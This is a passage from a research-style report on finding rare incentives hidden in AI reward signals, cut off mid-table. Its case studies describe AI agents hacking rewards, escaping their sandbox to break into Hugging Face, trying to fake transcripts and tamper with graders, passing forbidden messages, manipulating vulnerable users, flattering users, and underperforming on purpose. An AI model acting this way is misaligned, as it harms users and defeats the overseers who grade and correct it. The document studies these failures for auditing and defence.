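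These forecasts concern the model users will get, after training has amplified the behaviours it rewarded. A developer could use the same procedure before training by sampling the base policy on the training prompts. A sample of the size OpenAI uses would be large enough to detect the exploit in the running example, if someone has written a check for it.

### The need for a description

Every frequency estimate described here requires a description of the behaviour. Angell and colleagues need a judge that recognises harmful answers and a modified model that gives more of them. Jones and colleagues need a target output, and Eshra and colleagues need a measure of severity. None of these methods can estimate the frequency of an exploit that nobody has thought of. The 3/n rule has the same limit. If an auditor checks 3,000 programs for fake verdicts and finds none, fake verdicts probably occur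 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 programs, but the check sets no bound on any other exploit.

OpenAI's procedure partly avoids this problem, because an automated audit also reads the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, before the model's release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and recognised in hindsight. The audit can find only behaviour that appears in the sample, and Williams and colleagues say it should be able to detect behaviour that occurs about once in 33,000 replies.

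A description can also be broad enough to cover exploits without naming them. An analyst could estimate how often the reward exceeds an explanation's prediction by at least 4 points. In the running example, if the explanation predicts ordinary quality perfectly, this happens in every attempt that uses the exploit and in no others. The estimate would then give the exploit's frequency, but somebody would still have to read the attempts to find out what the policy was doing.

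## What documented reward failures show

Developers and researchers have published accounts of several rewards that went wrong, though they could describe only those rare behaviours that someone had noticed. The cases differ in how much of the reward or the traffic the incentive affected, what the aggregate measures showed beforehand, how people found the problem, and whether the behaviour was rare or easy to see.

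### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless habit to one reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, but no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric jumped. In November 2025, users complained that the new model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

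GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and a second investigation found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did:

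(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, compared with the half or so expected if creatures made no difference. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, and at least 16 of 21 independent datasets would favor creatures by chance only 1.3% of the time. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is unknown, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the reward's variance came from creatures.

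Creatures may well have explained very little of the variance in the reward. Suppose that they appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and added half a standard deviation to the reward. They would contribute 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.0025, to the variance, as much as the exploit in the running example. But by the amplification formula, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 would mention creatures in only 2.7% of answers and use the exploit in 69%. Incentives that explain the same share of variance can therefore have very different effects on the policy.

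According to OpenAI, the reward favoured a playful style, and some of the playful answers happened to mention goblins. An analyst could therefore have given a short, correct explanation of the reward, that it favoured playful language, without predicting any goblins.

The habit did not stay where OpenAI rewarded it. The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer and describes how a loop could reinforce it. Rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers then reuse some of those answers as examples for later models to imitate. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and further checks turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

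OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

This is good evidence for part of the worry. The usual measures missed a small incentive in a small part of the traffic, and its effect grew over several models and spread beyond the prompts where the incentive applied. But people probably noticed the effect because it involved an odd word. A preference for slightly worse medical advice would have stood out less.

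### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began moving users back to the previous version.

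OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

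OpenAI has not published the weight of the new signal, but an invented example shows how a modest weight could matter. Suppose that flattery loses 0.3 points under the primary reward and gains 0.5 under user feedback, and that feedback has weight w in the total. The net incentive to flatter is

−0.3 · (1 − w) + 0.5 · w.

Flattery lowers the policy's reward by 0.06 points at w = 0.30 and raises it by 0.06 at w = 0.45. The two effects cancel at w = 0.375. In a regression on the combined reward, flattery would then explain none of the variance, even though a slight increase in w would make flattery raise the reward. An explanation of a combined reward therefore applies only until the developers change the weights.

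The aggregate measures looked good before the release. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally positive. So were the A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. But some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the model because the users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

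The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, citing The New York Times, reports that users who tried the update returned to ChatGPT more often, but that the team responsible for the model's tone advised against releasing it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, people had doubts about the update and OpenAI followed the metrics instead.

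The averages missed the sycophancy because they measured approval, which the new reward also reinforced. A larger A/B test would have reduced the margin of error but repeated the mistake. The case is a strong argument against trusting aggregate scores, but it isn't an example of danger from rare behaviours, since the sycophancy was common enough for a few days of ordinary use to expose it.

### Length and formatting

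The best-documented reward failures are even more ordinary. Reward models often favour long answers, and length is easy to measure. The other formatting biases studied in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) involve paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text, all of which can simply be counted.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They used WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (artificially generated preferences between conversational replies). They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within a band could not come from large changes in length. The rest of the gain came from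 a shift to longer answers.

| Dataset | Correlation between length and reward | Variance explained by length | Share of the reward gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 52% | 98% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 30% | 47% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 45% | 73% |

The third column is the square of the second. In theory, the last two columns could be equal. If a reward is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts, the ideal policy raises each part's average by its variance divided by β, so a part that accounts for half the total variance supplies half the total gain. This is perhaps the strongest reason to care about variance explained, because for ordinary features it measures exactly what training will act on.

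In these experiments, length accounted for a considerably larger share of the gain than of the variance, perhaps because length is easier for a policy to change than substance. The comparison is rough because the correlations and the gains come from different samples. Still, a feature that explains half of the variance can account for nearly all of the gain from training, so finding such a feature is not grounds to assume that the other half will improve as well.

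Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the result to the untrained model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the full reward model. On the other two datasets the length-only reward did slightly better, at 59% against 58% and 64% against 63%. (The judges were themselves language models and may have had a bias towards length.)

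Later researchers isolated such biases by editing answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The preference models they tested chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose version 60.1% of the time. Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases for structure, but in more than half for vague answers and jargon. The size of a feature's effect therefore does not show whether it is an error, since a strong preference can closely match what people want.

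Length bias is easy to measure but has not been easy to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers (about 171 words), wordier correct answers (about 477 words) and incorrect answers (about 184 words). All five models had a length bias. An older model gave the wordy answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards long answers, gave them lower scores and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

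Correcting a reward can also replace one problem with another that is harder to see. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused these effects.

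Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the pressure to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on the answers the trained policy produces, which can lie outside the set. Among 30 published papers on such corrections, they found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out a shift.

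Length bias counts against the simplest form of the worry, because it was common, measurable and in the explained part of the reward. The same is true of LMArena voters' preference for answers that comply with toxic requests. But after an analyst finds and corrects a common incentive, they need to check the explanation again on the newly trained policy's attempts.

### Manipulating a small group of users

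Averages can also hide behaviour that affects only certain people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a setting that resembled therapy, most of these users rewarded sound advice. Some were gameable, like half of the users in the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, and rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits.

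Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it treated the other users properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

A small percentage of gameable users offers little protection because the formula for the ideal policy applies to each prompt separately. If the model can tell from the prompt which users are gameable, the ideal answers to them are the same whether they make up 2% or 100% of the population. A smaller share only slows learning, because the model has fewer examples to learn from.

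With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the initial model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests missed the problem. Reading a random sample of training conversations would have worked better, because the manipulation was obvious in the conversations where it occurred. If the model harms every gameable user and nobody else, 2% of its answers are harmful, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. That 2% rate is 200 times the frequency of the exploit in the running example.

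The remedies had side effects here too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the assistant books tickets with a faulty tool, it no longer lied that the booking had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

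The main limitation is that the users were simulated. In the main experiments, the background information included hints that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the results held without these hints. The experiments show that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a minority of users, but they don't estimate how many real users would reward such treatment.

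### Cheating that earned reward at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The agents had worked out how to generate valid flags within hours of starting their message board. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they researched ways to fake or delete parts of the transcripts and tamper with the scoring.

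Such a strong interest in grading suggests that earlier training had rewarded it, but METR did not investigate this, and earlier incidents from training were outside its scope. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives more direct evidence about training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it reach the library's files, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface did not allow, so it gained full control of the machine and changed the time there, which also earned reward. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from past runs and found that cheating had become more common over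 the training runs behind the incident, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files.

One result comes close to demonstrating the worry. Agents in training had occasionally left messages for one another through channels that OpenAI had not provided, and training reinforced this. In one run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious forms, such as passing on data other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. Such a change is easy to miss in the total. If 1% of attempts contained unauthorised messages and the serious ones rose from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 1,000, with no change in the rest, the total would rise only from 1% to 1.09%.

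OpenAI found the pattern only after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. It reported the trend but not the size of the rewards, and described training as a likely contributor. Nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to see whether the July behaviour disappears.

A separate result fits the same explanation, although it involves OpenAI's o3, which was not one of the models in the July incident. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes an experiment on versions of o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Researchers changed what these versions believed a grader would reward so that it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The models often did what they believed the grader would reward, and did so more often as training went on.

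Impossible tasks also seem to have mattered. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model despite many attempts, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for pass-or-fail checks, in which exploits make up most of the passes when honest success is rare enough. OpenAI had also mistakenly given its models some impossible tasks in training. An average over all tasks would dilute the impossible ones, where cheating was the only way to earn reward.

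### Cheating that spreads without training

Rare cheating can also become common while a model's parameters stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special code for particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test instead of failing the test or reporting it.

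In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and this record usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. The table gives results from several experiments for the most-tested model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
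| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat more often with the label than without it. The record also contains working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. Both effects probably contributed.

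Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%.

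This matters for estimates of rare behaviour, because the 3/n rule assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose that 1,000 agents share a record, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cheating unprompted, and 94% copy any accepted cheat they see. The chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is 9.5%. The average rate of cheating in the second round is then about 9%, roughly 900 times the rate for agents working alone. No team is close to this average, because about nine teams in ten have no cheating and in the rest nearly everyone cheats. A developer who tested five such teams would have a 61% chance of seeing no cheating.

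The experiments do not show that a 1-in-10,000 cheat would spread like this. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents keep cheating after they see a cheat accepted. Among agents that moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid cites Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) among the evidence that reward hacking learned in training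 can spread to unrelated tasks, but treats it as an open question whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set has lasting effects.

It is also unclear how much spreading contributed to the July break-in. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that did find it may have been easier to persuade than a typical agent.

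### Weighing the cases

The table compares the cases on the points that matter for judging a variance score.

| Case | Known size of the incentive or affected group | Aggregate measures beforehand | How people found it | Rare or in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature metaphors | 2.5% of responses, two thirds of mentions | No alarm | Odd wording, then word counts | Rare overall, concentrated in one personality |
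| GPT-4o sycophancy | Weight unpublished | Good | Testers' doubts, then public use | Plain view |
| Length bias | 30–52% of reward variance | Rising reward and win rates | Measuring length | Plain view |
| Manipulated users | 2% of simulated users | Benchmarks unchanged | Designed experiment | Rare overall, common in that group |
| Serious unauthorised messages | Unpublished | Overall rate flat | Review after an incident | Rare |
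| Cheating in teams | 7% of agents working alone | Low rate in solo tests | Designed experiment | Uncommon alone, very common after exposure |

OpenAI's training runs most strongly support the worry, because a rare behaviour earned reward and its serious forms increased while the total stayed flat. The creature metaphors show a similar process, with more complete evidence but a trivial outcome. Williams, Carroll and colleagues add that a small group of prompts can be enough for this to happen. Sycophancy and length bias count against the idea that rare incentives are the main danger. Both were common, and reading a short list of features would probably have revealed them. Vaid's results concern a different danger, in which a low average rate is a poor guide even without further training.

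None of the documented cases directly tests a variance score, because no account describes a developer who explained a reward before training, obtained a high R squared, and then found a dangerous incentive in the unexplained part.

The cases also cannot show how often tails are dangerous, because people either noticed these failures and wrote about them or created them on purpose. People are more likely to notice common failures. Suppose there were 20 common failures and 200 rare ones, and developers noticed 90% of the common ones and 2% of the rare ones. The published record would contain 18 common failures and 4 rare ones, so rare failures would seem to be 18% of the total when they were actually 91%.

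But the record can also exaggerate the danger. A rare incentive that training never amplifies causes no incident, so nobody reports it. If 1,000 rewards each contained a rare incentive and training amplified only four, readers would find four reports. Every incentive they read about would have grown, although only 0.4% of the total did. Companies also choose which incidents to describe, and some, such as the one involving goblins, are easier to publish than most.

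To estimate the proportion, researchers would need a set of rewards chosen before anyone knew how training would turn out, including those where nothing went wrong. Lyu and colleagues come closest, since they also report the runs that ended without an exploit. But they planted the worthless answers themselves, so although one in three of their runs ended in an exploit, that rate can't be applied to rewards in general.

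## Searching the unexplained part and reporting what was found

A variance score reduces thousands of residuals to one number, but an analyst can still read the attempts behind them. A full search for rare incentives has five steps: read the attempts with the largest residuals, read those with the highest scores, compare the base policy with later checkpoints, search for outputs that maximise the reward, and test each suspicion with matched pairs of answers.

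### Reading the largest residuals

A rare incentive adds little to the variance, but it produces a large residual in every attempt where it applies, so sorting by residual brings those attempts to the top. The analyst should fit the explanation to one set of attempts and sort another, because an explanation with thousands of features can fit a single strange attempt exactly and leave no residual.

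The analyst can remove some of the noise before reading any attempts. The first step is to subtract each prompt's average residual, because the usual kind of reward model learns only differences between answers. If the reward comes from a language model whose scores vary between readings, the analyst can also have it rescore the top attempts. Averaging 16 new scores cuts the random variation to a quarter, so attempts that were merely lucky drop down the list. Rescoring doesn't help with a trained reward model, which gives exactly the same score each time.

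Strongly negative residuals also matter. If a judge punishes attempts that admit a task is impossible, training will make those admissions rarer.

If the attempts at the top share one ordinary property, such as being very long, this step has failed because the explanation is missing a common feature. The analyst should add that feature and sort again.

### Reading the highest scores

An incentive that the explanation already includes leaves no residual. On LMArena, the preference for answers that comply with toxic requests was in the explained part, so sorting by residual would not have revealed it. The analyst should therefore also read the highest-scoring attempts, whatever their residuals, and compare each with a middling answer to the same prompt. Estimates of the tail's shape don't show whether the top answers are good, so they can't replace this reading.

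A language model can do much of the reading, but it may share the judge's weaknesses. For example, if the judge mistakes a printed line for an official verdict, the language model may make the same mistake. It is a warning sign if the language model approves of every top attempt. The analyst can check for this problem by adding a few attempts with known flaws and counting how many the language model catches.

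### Comparing the base policy with later checkpoints

An incentive too rare to appear in the first sample may show up once training has amplified it. The analyst scores attempts from later checkpoints, applies the original explanation to them unchanged, and fits a new explanation to the same attempts. If the original fits much worse than the new one, the features that only the new one uses suggest what has changed. If both fit badly, probably no feature captures the new behaviour yet, and the analyst has to return to reading residuals.

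A falling R squared can also be a false alarm, because it drops whenever training narrows the spread of the explained part of the reward. In that case, the average and variance of the residuals would show that nothing new had appeared.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare the two policies without using the original reward at all. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty can be rearranged to give

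r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant for each prompt.

In the running example at β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by 22,026. The natural logarithm of that number is 10, and multiplying that by β gives the bonus of 5.

To estimate the ratio, Beigi and colleagues take one answer from the trained policy and four from the base policy, and train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network's score for an answer serves as the reconstructed reward. They tested the method on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 89–93% of the answers in the top tenth. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the original trained policies, so their answers were nearly as good.

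They then break the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder. Its training loss has an extra term for errors in the reward:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w · h − w · ĥ)²

Here h is the final activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and w is the weights that turn the activation into a score. The second term penalizes losing a direction that affects the reward, but this penalty is averaged over the training data, so a rare direction still gets little weight.

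Beigi and colleagues treat a feature as suspect if its average contribution to the reward in known exploits is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. This rule makes it easy for rare features to count as suspect. A feature active in 1 of 10,000 ordinary answers qualifies if it is active in about 2% of the exploits. To limit false alarms, they repeat the calculation on 1,000 random samples of ordinary answers and apply a correction that aims to keep false findings to 5% of the features they flag. For a policy that exploited length, they found 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Their combined contribution identified exploits with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.79 for a simple rule based on length.

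The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of an exploit, so somebody has to notice the exploit first. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated behaviour. Researchers could find the examples by reading residuals, and the method could then show which other features are associated with them.

### Searching for outputs that maximise the reward

Samples from a policy contain only what that policy tends to do. An analyst with access to the reward model can instead search for the answers that score highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model.

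One model gave high scores to "love" and the obscure word "sonder", coined in 2012, while a second model from the same developer gave a high score to "freedom". In both models, some terms for minority groups scored among the lowest. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors rank thousands of things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but about 6,600th in the models' average ranking. The researchers suspect that such terms appear too often in the rejected examples of safety training data. A policy would seldom give any of these words as a complete answer, so an ordinary sample probably wouldn't reveal the problem in this form.

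Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used the reward model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. In one model, the best single token scored about 4.6, but a short string of asterisks and the word "LIFE" scored 9.4. This suggests that the model rewards bold text, but confirming it would require comparing matched pairs of answers with and without bold.

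Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and a policy may never produce them. If rewards follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 makes an output with a reward of 10 about 66 million times as likely. But a string of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 starts at 1 in 10⁶⁰, and multiplying that by 66 million makes no practical difference. If the search returns only strings like this, it has found errors in the reward model that this training would not reach. A better target for the search is

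r(y)/β + log π₀(y),

which is the logarithm of the ideal policy's probability for an output, apart from a constant. Maximising it favours outputs that the policy could actually come to produce.

### Testing suspicions with matched pairs

Many of the suspicions that come from reading and searching will be wrong. A matched pair tests one suspicion by comparing two answers that are as similar as possible except in one respect. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) starts answers with short phrases that identify a demographic group, and reports racial and gender bias in reward models trained on various public datasets. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compares similar answers with and without the word "AI", using 1,000 prompts. Three reward models designed to be robust all favoured the answers with the word, one of them in 96.8% of pairs.

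Twenty pairs are often enough to detect a strong effect. If a feature has no effect, each pair is a coin flip, and the answer with the feature wins 16 or more of the 20 only 0.6% of the time. But an analyst who tests 100 features with no effect this way should still expect about 0.6 false alarms.

A reward can also pass a matched-pair test and still amplify the behaviour. In *Alignment Tampering*, the policy's answers with the unwanted keyword were also better in other ways, so even reward models with no bias towards the keyword scored them higher. The analyst therefore also has to check whether the policy's own attempts tend to get higher rewards when they show the behaviour.

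Language models can both propose and test explanations of what a reward signal favours. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model of 4 to 12 billion parameters to compare two scored answers and describe what earned one of them the higher score. Another model then adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the reward moves as predicted in both cases. Further training uses descriptions that pass as good examples and plausible ones that fail as bad examples.

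He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three descriptions per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. More than half of the trained tool's descriptions therefore failed. Some failures may come from the rewriting, since a model asked to remove one behaviour can easily change something else. He and colleagues mention earlier work that corrects for this by rewriting each answer twice.

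Researchers examined 50 pairs scored by one reward model and identified six suspicious preferences: padding, prestigious language, repetition of the user's own details, unrequested suggestions for extra uses, assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then added these behaviours to the worse answers in a preference dataset and trained the reward model to still prefer the better answers. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of general preference data instead raised the score to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain came from having more preference data.

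Fifty pairs contain 100 answers, so an exploit that occurs in 1 of 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of appearing among them. The tool would be more useful for rare incentives if the analyst gave it the attempts with the largest residuals instead of a random sample.

The same comparison is possible inside the network. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. One such model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. The researchers labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly, and used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity differed between those steps and the rest. They then scored each step with a suspect feature set to different values and averaged the results:

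adjusted score = Σ P(z) · (score with the feature set to z),

where P(z) is how often the feature takes the value z in the data. A step then gains nothing from having the feature. For a feature that is almost always zero, the adjustment amounts to removing it.

When the adjusted scores were used to choose between partial solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. Adjusting the suspect features lowered the scores of bad steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected normal steps, while adjusting random features had almost no effect on either. The method therefore found features that affect the scores of bad steps, but a wrong step that scored 0.973 would typically still score about 0.93 after the adjustment.

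The statistical filter used by Song and colleagues also tends to remove rare features. It keeps a feature only if the absolute value of its t-statistic exceeds 4. The t-statistic is the difference between the feature's averages in bad and normal steps, divided by the standard error of that difference. If a feature is either on or off, is active in k of many bad steps and is never active in normal ones, its t-statistic is about √k. Such a feature must therefore be active in about 16 labelled bad steps to pass.

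Removing a confirmed incentive may take more than one method. Fein and colleagues found that a simple linear correction inside the reward model reduced some biases, but others persisted.

### Tests with planted behaviours

In an ordinary audit, the auditors can't tell what they missed. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group looks for it, so the right answer is known. In the best-known example, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as chocolate in every recipe, and trained it to conceal them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all the auditing teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

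People can play the game only once before they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent agents would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooled agents either made similar mistakes or failed to recognise some correct answers. Searching the training data and inspecting features were both essential. The agents had been developed on this game, which may have inflated their success rate.

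A separate Anthropic agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers described to it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, but the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

Kocher and colleagues tested a much simpler method on an open copy of the model with 52 beliefs. They ran the model and its base version on the same ordinary text and recorded which possible next tokens had gained the most from training at each position. The most frequent of these included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and the full set was related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. On Spanish or multilingual text, the method also found words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. The tokens suggest topics to investigate but don't reveal the beliefs themselves. The belief about Kotlin was that reward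 models penalise one particular kind of code, and an auditor would need matched pairs to discover that.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little, in contrast to Anthropic's earlier result for interpretability tools, so the evidence for looking inside the model is still mixed.

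We can learn little about false alarms from these success rates. In *AuditBench*, the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure how often the auditor would accuse a clean model. Kocher and colleagues describe another game that did include clean models. Two of the five models were underperforming on purpose, and the auditors had to find them, but they classified only one of the five correctly.

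All of these games plant the flaw in a model's behaviour or beliefs. To test a variance score, researchers would plant the flaw in the reward instead. They would choose a behaviour, measure its frequency p in the base policy, add a bonus b whenever it occurs, and give auditors the reward, the base policy and an explanation with its R squared. Some rewards would have no bonus. Repeating this for many values of p and b would show how often auditors find an incentive of a given size and how often they report one that isn't there. Training a policy on each reward would then show which missed incentives mattered.

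The results would also show whether auditors searched well or were lucky. Auditors who read only a random sample of attempts can find an exploit no more often than such samples contain it, so a higher success rate would have to come from searching beyond the sample.

### An audit of the running example

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 attempts by the base policy and an explanation that predicts 80% of the variance in ordinary quality. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the exploit, the chance that the sample contains it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. In the other 37% of audits, no method of sorting the attempts will find it.

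If the exploit appears, its position in the list depends on the size of the bonus and the quality of the explanation. The table shows where a single typical exploit would rank among the 10,000 attempts.

| Bonus | Sorted by reward | Sorted by residual, 80% explained | Sorted by residual, 95% explained |
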